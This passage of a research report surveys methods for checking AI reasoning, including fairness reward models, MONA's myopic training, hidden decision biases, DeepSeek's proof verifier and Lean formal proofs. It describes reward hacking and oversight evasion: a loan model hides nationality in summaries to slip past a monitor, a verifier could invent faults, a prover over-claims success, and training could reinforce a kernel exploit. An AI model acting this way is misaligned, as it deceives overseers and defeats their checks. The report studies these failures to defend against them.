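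They also planted a shortcut in HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. They gave each training question an added passage with many details related to the right answer, but not the answer itself. The trained model then scored almost 100% when the passage in a test question pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost 0% when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without these passages scored slightly above 60% in all three cases.

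The researchers blame the hidden reasoning. In the first round of training on HotpotQA, when the model used only written reasoning, the misleading passage accounted for about 20% of errors. From the second round, when hidden states began to replace the written steps, the passage accounted for nearly all errors. But by then the model had also trained longer on the shortcut, and the researchers did not train a comparison model that kept writing out its steps. The experiments show that patterns in training data can bias a model, but they do not show that written steps would have prevented the bias.

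Even a tool that could read the hidden states might not have helped, because the answers seem to have depended very little on them. In a separate test on MMLU, Zhang and colleagues swapped reasoning steps between questions. Swapping written steps reduced the Llama model's accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%, but swapping hidden steps left it at about 61%.

### Deleting biased steps

Researchers can search written reasoning for stereotypes. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, using BBQ, a set of more than 58,000 questions about social groups. Many of the questions deliberately omit the information needed to answer them. In one, a grandfather and granddaughter are trying to book an Uber, and the model must say which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning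 chose the grandfather, and its written reasoning was that he was older and perhaps less familiar with smartphones.

The researchers had GPT-4o score the bias in every reasoning step from 0 to 4. They then took questions that the reasoning model had got wrong and gave an ordinary model of the same size either all the reasoning model's steps or only those that had scored 0.

| Model given the reasoning | Its answers without that reasoning | Accuracy with all steps | Accuracy with biased steps deleted |
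|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All right | 5.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | All right | 16.0% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All wrong | 2.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | All wrong | 1.7% | 54.3% |

Deleting the biased steps helped in all four cases. In the first two rows, however, the models had answered every question correctly on their own, so even the cleaned reasoning made them less accurate than no reasoning.

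The improvement may also have little to do with bias. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it scored the steps, so it may have marked down any step that argued for a different one. Deleting those steps removes the argument for the wrong answer, whether or not that argument relied on a stereotype. Wu and colleagues did not have people check the scores, and they report no comparison with deleting the same number of other steps.

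Removing reasoning altogether is not an attractive remedy. Across all of BBQ, the small reasoning model answered 92% of questions correctly, compared with 80% for its ordinary counterpart. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) also reports that models perform worse with reasoning switched off, even though social bias can accumulate during reasoning.

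### A verifier that scores fairness

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a PRM to score steps for fairness instead of correctness. It works as follows:

1. Four Llama models wrote many solutions to 4,395 BBQ questions, which gave 255,000 reasoning steps.
2. GPT-4o-mini labelled a step as biased if it used a stereotype or made an assumption about someone because of their group. It flagged 53,500 steps, or 21%.
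3. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model to predict these labels. It gives each step a score between 0 (biased) and 1 (fair).
4. For each new decision, a language model writes 32 solutions. A solution's score, *r*, is the average of its step scores, and its vote has a weight proportional to exp(*r*/τ).

The setting τ controls how much fairness counts. In one example, the task was to judge whether a defendant was likely to reoffend. One solution stated that the defendant was a 21-year-old Black man and that this group had higher reoffending rates, and concluded that the risk was high. That step scored 0.41 and the whole solution 0.70. Another solution treated race as neutral, concluded that the risk was low, and scored 0.93. With τ at 0.2, the second solution gets about 3.2 times the weight of the first. With τ at 0.01, it gets about 12 billion times the weight, so the highest-scoring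 solution practically decides the outcome alone.

The researchers tested the verifier on three tasks it had not trained on: predicting reoffending, deciding whether to remove online comments, and identifying people's occupations from short biographies. They measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups. Suppose a system correctly flags 70% of Black reoffenders and 60% of white reoffenders. Among defendants who do not reoffend, it wrongly flags 40% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants. The "equalised opportunity" gap is the 10-point difference in correct flags. The "equalised odds" gap adds the 15-point difference in wrong flags, for a total of 25 points.

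With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the reweighted vote reduced both gaps wherever they applied, compared with either a single solution or a majority vote:

| Task | Groups compared | Reduction in the gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Black and white defendants | 25–75%, for wrong flags | No significant loss |
| Comment removal | Religions and sexual orientations | Up to 40% | About 4 points higher |
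| Occupation | Men and women | More than 20% | No significant loss |

Instructing the model to be fair reduced some gaps but greatly reduced accuracy. However, the verifier did not make the decisions fair. The equalised odds gap between comments about different religions started above 60 points and fell by more than ten, so a large gap probably remained. The results were also less consistent with a different model, Mistral-7B. On reoffending, the reweighted vote had a larger equalised opportunity gap than a majority vote, although its equalised odds gap was smaller.

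Hall and colleagues also trained a whole-solution verifier on GPT-4o-mini's labels, counting a solution as biased if any of its steps was. This resembles OpenAI's small-scale experiment, in which one judge supplied both the step labels and the whole-solution labels. The whole-solution verifier did about as well as the step verifier at predicting reoffending, but on comment removal the step verifier reduced the gaps by over ten points more. A whole-solution verifier trained on BBQ's answer key made the racial gaps in reoffending predictions worse. Having a model read the reasoning therefore mattered on both tasks, but labelling each step clearly helped only on comment removal.

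The labels are questionable. Three of the paper's authors each labelled 100 steps. They agreed with one another 88% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini 75% of the time, which the paper calls substantial agreement. But most steps are unbiased, so two labellers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, averaged only 0.23 between people and GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.61 between people.

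GPT-4o-mini tended to flag any mention of a group as biased, even when a step only repeated the question. It missed implicit bias and often accepted invented details that fitted a stereotype. Averaging the step scores is also a problem because it treats every step as equally important. For example, two solutions scored 0.744 and 0.745, although the first mentioned a racial stereotype but based its decision on other factors, while the second used the stereotype in its decision.

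### Judging each action without its later results

The fairness verifier only reweighted finished solutions, so the models writing them could not adapt to it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested step feedback during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with later rewards, so a model can learn to set up those rewards in advance. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", excludes later rewards from an action's credit. It credits action *i* with *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is the action's own reward and *a*ᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

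The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. DeepMind had made a similar argument about agents that tamper with their feedback.

To test this in a case of bias, the researchers invented a set of loan applications. They accepted an application if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, then reversed 30% of these decisions at random. They then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected applicant English. A model that compares income with expenses will match 70% of the recorded decisions, while a model that uses nationality can match all of them.

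Gemini 1.5 Flash first summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. A second Gemini model penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. Each decision scored 1 if it matched the recorded decision and −1 otherwise. Without using nationality, the model can match at most 70% of the recorded decisions, for an average score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

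| Training | Average decision reward | Penalty for mentioning nationality (maximum 1) | Effect of changing only the nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Above 0.4 | Below 0.002 | Large fall in reward |
| MONA | About 0.4 | Below 0.002 | Almost none |

Both models received the same feedback on their summaries, so checking that step did not prevent the bias. With ordinary training, the model learned to write summaries that did not mention the nationality but let it work out the nationality later. With MONA, the model had no incentive to do this, because the reward for a summary did not depend on the decision that followed.

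The penalty seems to have had little effect on either model. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded references to nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still conveyed nationality indirectly. They think Gemini tended not to mention nationality even before training.

The overseer's judgement also has to be independent of later results. In another version, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scored the summary by the outcome. Nationality then affected the decisions again, even under MONA. The rollout labels common in mathematics may have the same problem, because they also score a step by what happens after it.

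MONA gives up some measured reward. In the loan experiment it gave up as much as 0.6 per application, the difference between 0.4 and a perfect 1, but this was reward the designers did not want the model to earn. In other tasks the lost reward could come from good strategies that an overseer would not recognise. The researchers' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems.

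The loan result also depends on splitting the task into two steps. If the model had read the application and made the decision in a single action, there would have been no later reward to cut off, and MONA would have rewarded the use of nationality unless the overseer penalised it. The invented data were extreme as well, since nationality predicted every decision perfectly.

### True statements with different emphasis

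An argument can be biased even if every statement in it is true. The bias may lie in which facts the model mentions or how much weight it gives them, and a verifier that checks only whether each step is valid will miss it.

One loan applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the applicant was Welsh, the summary described this as a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, the summary warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. A strict checker could object to the Welsh version, because expenses took up 99% of income, but not to the English version, which is accurate.

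Another summary from the ordinarily trained model contained no such error. It stressed that the applicant's credit history was missing, which was true of every application because the researchers had left it out. If a model raises this point only about English applicants, its decisions will be biased even though each summary will pass a fact-check.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar behaviour in models that nobody had trained to be biased. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model suggested attributes that might matter and, for each one, wrote two versions of each application meant to differ only in that attribute. The researchers counted an attribute as an unstated bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the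 cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for otherwise matching applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one application and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A single pair could differ by chance, because models do not always give the same answer twice, so the evidence for bias is the overall difference across 2,500 applications.

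All the gender biases the researchers detected favoured women, and all the racial biases favoured minorities. They use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions and leave open whether a shift is unfair. Some pairs may have differed in more than the intended attribute, although a model judge filtered out many of these.

The study includes one comparison relevant to outcome supervision. QwQ-32B, which was trained with RLVR, showed the same number of unstated biases in loan decisions as a related model without that training, although the biases differed. The study did not make a similar comparison for a model trained with step supervision.

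Arcuschin and colleagues found these biases by comparing decisions, and used the written reasoning only to check whether the model had mentioned them. A verifier that reads one application at a time cannot find such biases, however small the steps it checks, because either treatment of the debt ratio might be reasonable on its own. A bank could fix the weight of each factor in advance and have a verifier enforce it, but the verifier would then check only compliance with those weights, which could themselves be biased.

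### Biases of the verifier

A step verifier can also add its own biases. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps greatly outnumber wrong ones. PRMs trained on such data tend to reward fluent writing and steps that look plausible in isolation.

Length is another irrelevant influence. *CoLD* (2025) describes PRMs that give higher scores to long steps and to wordy features such as redundant phrasing. One of its remedies subtracts α × ℓ from a step's score, where ℓ is the number of tokens and α is the penalty per token. If α is 0.001, a 20-token step loses 0.02 and a 120-token step loses 0.12. This fixed penalty also lowers the scores of steps that need to be long, so *CoLD* combines it with a second model that estimates how much of the score comes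 from style.

Verifiers that score whole answers have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while some of the best recent ones overcorrected and penalised them.

The labels for Hall and colleagues' fairness verifier often marked text as biased merely for mentioning a group. The researchers suggest using the verifier's scores in reinforcement learning, but a model could then raise its score by not mentioning race or religion while still letting them affect its decisions, much as the ordinarily trained loan model did with nationality.

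## Checking proofs, from model graders to formal proof checkers

A problem that asks for a proof usually states the conclusion. Every attempt to show that *n*² + *n* is always even ends with the same claim, so checking only the final answer would pass them all. Researchers instead check the reasoning, either by training a language model to grade proofs or by translating the proof into a formal language that a program can check.

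### A model that marks proofs

In 2025, DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs, although its earlier R1 paper had listed process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why rewarding final answers was no longer enough: a model can reach the right answer by luck, and many proof problems have no final answer to check. Models trained on final answers were also poor judges of proofs, often accepting ones with obvious flaws.

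The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write and repeatedly revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a random sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that reads a proof, lists its faults and predicts the mark. If the expert's mark is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the reward is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, provided the output follows the required format.

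This reward depends only on the mark, so it has the same weakness as outcome supervision. Given a flawed proof, the verifier could earn full reward by predicting 0 and inventing a fault. Balcan and colleagues draw the same distinction in their theory of verifiers. A verifier that never passes a bad step never passes a bad proof, but another could reject every bad proof and still pass some bad steps.

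Shao and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second check, which they call meta-verification. Mathematicians scored the verifier's written analyses on whether the faults were real and justified the mark, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. The verifier's reward became

*R* = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta,

so a correct mark backed by an invented fault earns little or nothing. On a validation set, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier supplied those quality scores as well as part of the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier tends to approve.

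### Rewarding a model for admitting its mistakes

The researchers used the verifier to train a prover, the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. The verifier's mark for the proof counts for 0.76 of the total. The other 0.24 depends on how close the prover's own mark is to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verification score for its self-analysis. If that score is always 1, the rewards are:

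| Verifier's mark | Prover's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the failure and nothing if it claims success. The best strategy is to find and fix the faults before finishing.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took people longer to find. Shao and colleagues automated the marking by running many independent analyses of each new proof and having the meta-verifier vote on every reported fault. If the votes confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark, the proof got that mark. If they confirmed no reported fault, it got 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed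 well with expert judgement.

How much repeated reading helps depends on how visible a fault is. If the readings were independent, the chance of missing a fault 64 times would be:

| Chance that one reading finds the fault | Chance that 64 readings all miss it |
|---|---|
| 20% | Less than one in a million |
| 5% | 4% |
| 1% | 53% |

The readings all come from one model, so they are not really independent. If the model cannot detect a certain kind of mistake, repeating the reading will not catch it.

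### Contest results

For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs using the reported faults, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses or 16 rounds had passed. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proof.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
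| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human competitor. When the system failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

Because people marked these proofs, the results are good evidence that a model can learn to write sound ones. The answer-trained models in MathOlympiadEval never soundly derived an answer to an International Mathematical Olympiad problem. But DeepSeek used a newer model and far more computing power per problem, so the difference is not all due to the reward. The paper also compares DeepSeek's prover with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems. The prover scored higher in every category, but this is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier marked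 the proofs, and the prover had trained on that verifier's scores.

The verifier checks the whole argument closely but gives one score per proof, as the rubric reward model does for solutions. Meta-verification is closer to step feedback because it tests whether a particular fault is real, but the prover's reward still doesn't identify which line lowered the score. The results support checking the reasoning, but they don't show whether rewarding each step separately would have worked better.

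Models also check proofs for research problems, where expert markers are harder to find. For OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, researchers passed drafts between an internal model and ChatGPT for verification and style, and for some problems used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be.

### What Lean's kernel checks

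*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one with every step checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof doesn't depend on a grader's judgement. Until recently, people had to translate proofs into this form by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines.

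That proof is in Lean, which Hales describes as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A theorem of the form "if A, then B" works like a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks that every function in a finished proof receives exactly the kind of input it requires. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as containing only the minimum needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic.

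Most users rely on tactics to write these expressions. Tactics are programs that search for a proof or fill in routine parts. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic doesn't threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. A language model's output goes through the same check, however the model produced it.

Checking proofs in Lean rules out many of the faults that Mang and colleagues found in solutions with right answers. One was dividing by *x* without ruling out 0. Lean's standard theorem for cancelling a factor *x* requires a proof that *x* is not 0 as an input, and the kernel rejects an argument that leaves it out. Another was testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and declaring a general rule. Those cases prove the rule for only three numbers, and Lean requires a proof that covers every *n*. Fluent or confident writing makes no difference, because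 the kernel checks only the formal proof.

### Two lines that Lean accepts

Here are two Lean theorems about the price of the shirt from the start of the report:

```
theorem price : 40 - 40 / 4 - 5 = 25 := rfl
theorem shortcut : 40 - 15 = 25 := rfl
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement. The proof is `rfl`, which makes Lean calculate both sides and confirm that they match. Lean accepts both lines. It would reject the same proof of `40 / 4 = 15`, the false step in the flawed solution, because the left side comes to 10. But the second theorem leaves that step out and starts from the 15. What remains is true, so the kernel accepts it, and a person has to notice that it is no longer the problem about the shirt.

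Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a subtler example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The post's two lines of code import Lean's mathematical library and define this statement for all natural numbers. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the code because it only defines the statement and doesn't prove it.

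A false statement of this kind does limited harm because nobody will be able to prove it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, as the second shirt theorem shows, because it can be proved and readers think the proof establishes more than it does.

An expert can spot the problem with 0 at a glance, but modern theorems can take thousands of lines just to state. In 2026 the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose proof had filled thousands of journal pages. The formalisation runs to 43.1 million lines, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. A post on Xena reports that the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

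According to the post, the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable for a classification, which claims that a list is complete. A badly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list, which would make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. The argument doesn't rule out a statement that is too weak, because such a statement could still be proved.

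While formalising the classification, Cureton and colleagues also found a problem in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Human readers had missed the problem, and the team had to prove the theorem another way.

### What else has to be trusted

Lean marks a proved theorem with blue ticks, which, according to its manual, mean that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and in the files it imports. Someone can therefore prove any statement by adding an axiom that implies it.

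A tool called Comparator guards against this. A person writes the statement in one file, leaving the proof blank, and the untrusted proof goes in another file. Comparator checks that the proof proves that statement and uses only permitted axioms. The example in Lean's documentation permits only three axioms. Users can also have the proof checked by a second, independently written kernel called nanoda.

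The kernel can have bugs too. The July 2026 release notes for Lean 4.32.2 describe one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false, even under Comparator. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a separate bug in nanoda. Developers have since fixed both. An ordinary sign error is unlikely to trigger such a bug, but training that rewards a model for whatever Lean accepts would reinforce an exploit if the model came across one.

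Running a formal proof checker can also require a powerful computer. The Xena post describes an attempt to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, made at Anthropic's request. The author's own computer quickly ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Step labels from formal tools

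Formal tools can supply labels for training an ordinary PRM, even though most reasoning is not written in Lean. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025, first titled *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools*). Their method, FoVer, uses the automated solver Z3 to check steps in logic problems and the proof assistant Isabelle to check steps in formal proofs.

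A solver can test a step by looking for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose a solution contains these two lines:

1. If it rains, the match stops. The match stopped.
2. So it rained.

The solver marks line 2 wrong because it does not follow: the match could have stopped on a dry day. This way of labelling steps needs no human labeller and no rollouts, and a correct final answer reached by luck cannot change the label. Kamoi and colleagues had the tools judge each step independently, so a valid inference from a false earlier line can count as correct, whereas the labellers for PRM800K stopped at the first mistake.

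*VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) reports that verifiers trained on these labels also improved on informal tasks, including competition mathematics, general knowledge questions and judging whether one English sentence follows from another. This would be notable support for the claim that step supervision generalises, because the verifiers had trained only on symbolic logic and formal proofs. Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, had found that PRMs trained on ordinary mathematics helped little in subjects without much calculation.

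Formal tools can also supply rewards during training. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model writes each step's claim in a formal language, and a prover checks the steps. The model doesn't have to construct the formal proofs, which is the hardest part for a small model. The paper reports significantly sounder reasoning on complex logic problems. Its experiments cover only logic, where turning a sentence into a formal claim is relatively easy.

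### A bound on transfer

Rahman and Alsharari set out to explain why training on formal labels should help elsewhere. Their main theorem limits a verifier's average error on new tasks. In simplified form:

test error ≤ training error + Δ + *D* + 2*DL* + *S*

Δ is the share of labels the formal tool gets wrong, which should be close to 0. *D* measures how much the steps in the new tasks differ from those in training, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. *L* measures how sharply the verifier's score can change between similar steps. *S* stands for two terms that depend on the verifier's flexibility and shrink as the training set grows.

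More data reduces only *S*, so if *D* is 0.3, no number of labels can bring the limit below 0.3. Taken literally, steps written in logical symbols hardly overlap with steps written in English, which puts *D* near 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the error is at most 100%, which is true of any verifier, so it doesn't explain the transfer.

The paper's numbers don't fit the theorem either. For a *D* of 0.30 it lists a limit of 0.252, which is lower than the contribution of *D* alone. Another row pairs an error of 0.082 with an accuracy of 78.6%, which would normally mean an error of about 0.21. The best-of-N formula is also wrong, because it selects the solution with the highest total score even though the verifier's score is the probability that a step is wrong. FoVer's transfer may well be real, but *VeriBound* adds little evidence for it.

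### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements among other changes. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that there were probably more errors to find.

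Not every manuscript had a formal proof. For an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model had formalised every argument in Lean. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised formalisations of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. According to the repository's description, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some of the unformalised results "could have issues". Xena estimates that around 45% of the papers had some Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers had any.

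Three withdrawals are very little evidence that formal checking kept the other papers free of such errors. If 55% of the papers had no Lean code, three papers picked at random would all come from that group about 17% of the time. These three withdrawals weren't independent, because one sign error caused all of them, and a single random error would have a 55% chance of falling in an unformalised paper. OpenAI may also have formalised the easier papers first.

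The better reason to expect fewer errors in the formalised papers is that Lean will not compile a proof that depends on a wrong sign, provided the formal proof covers the argument containing it. The formal proofs in this release did not always cover the paper's full argument. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that, for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. In some cases the code proves only intermediate results, perhaps because the formalisation was unfinished when OpenAI published.

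One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code compiled and proves Corollary 5.4, which the post calls an impressive achievement in itself. But a sign error in the rest of the argument could still have gone unnoticed.
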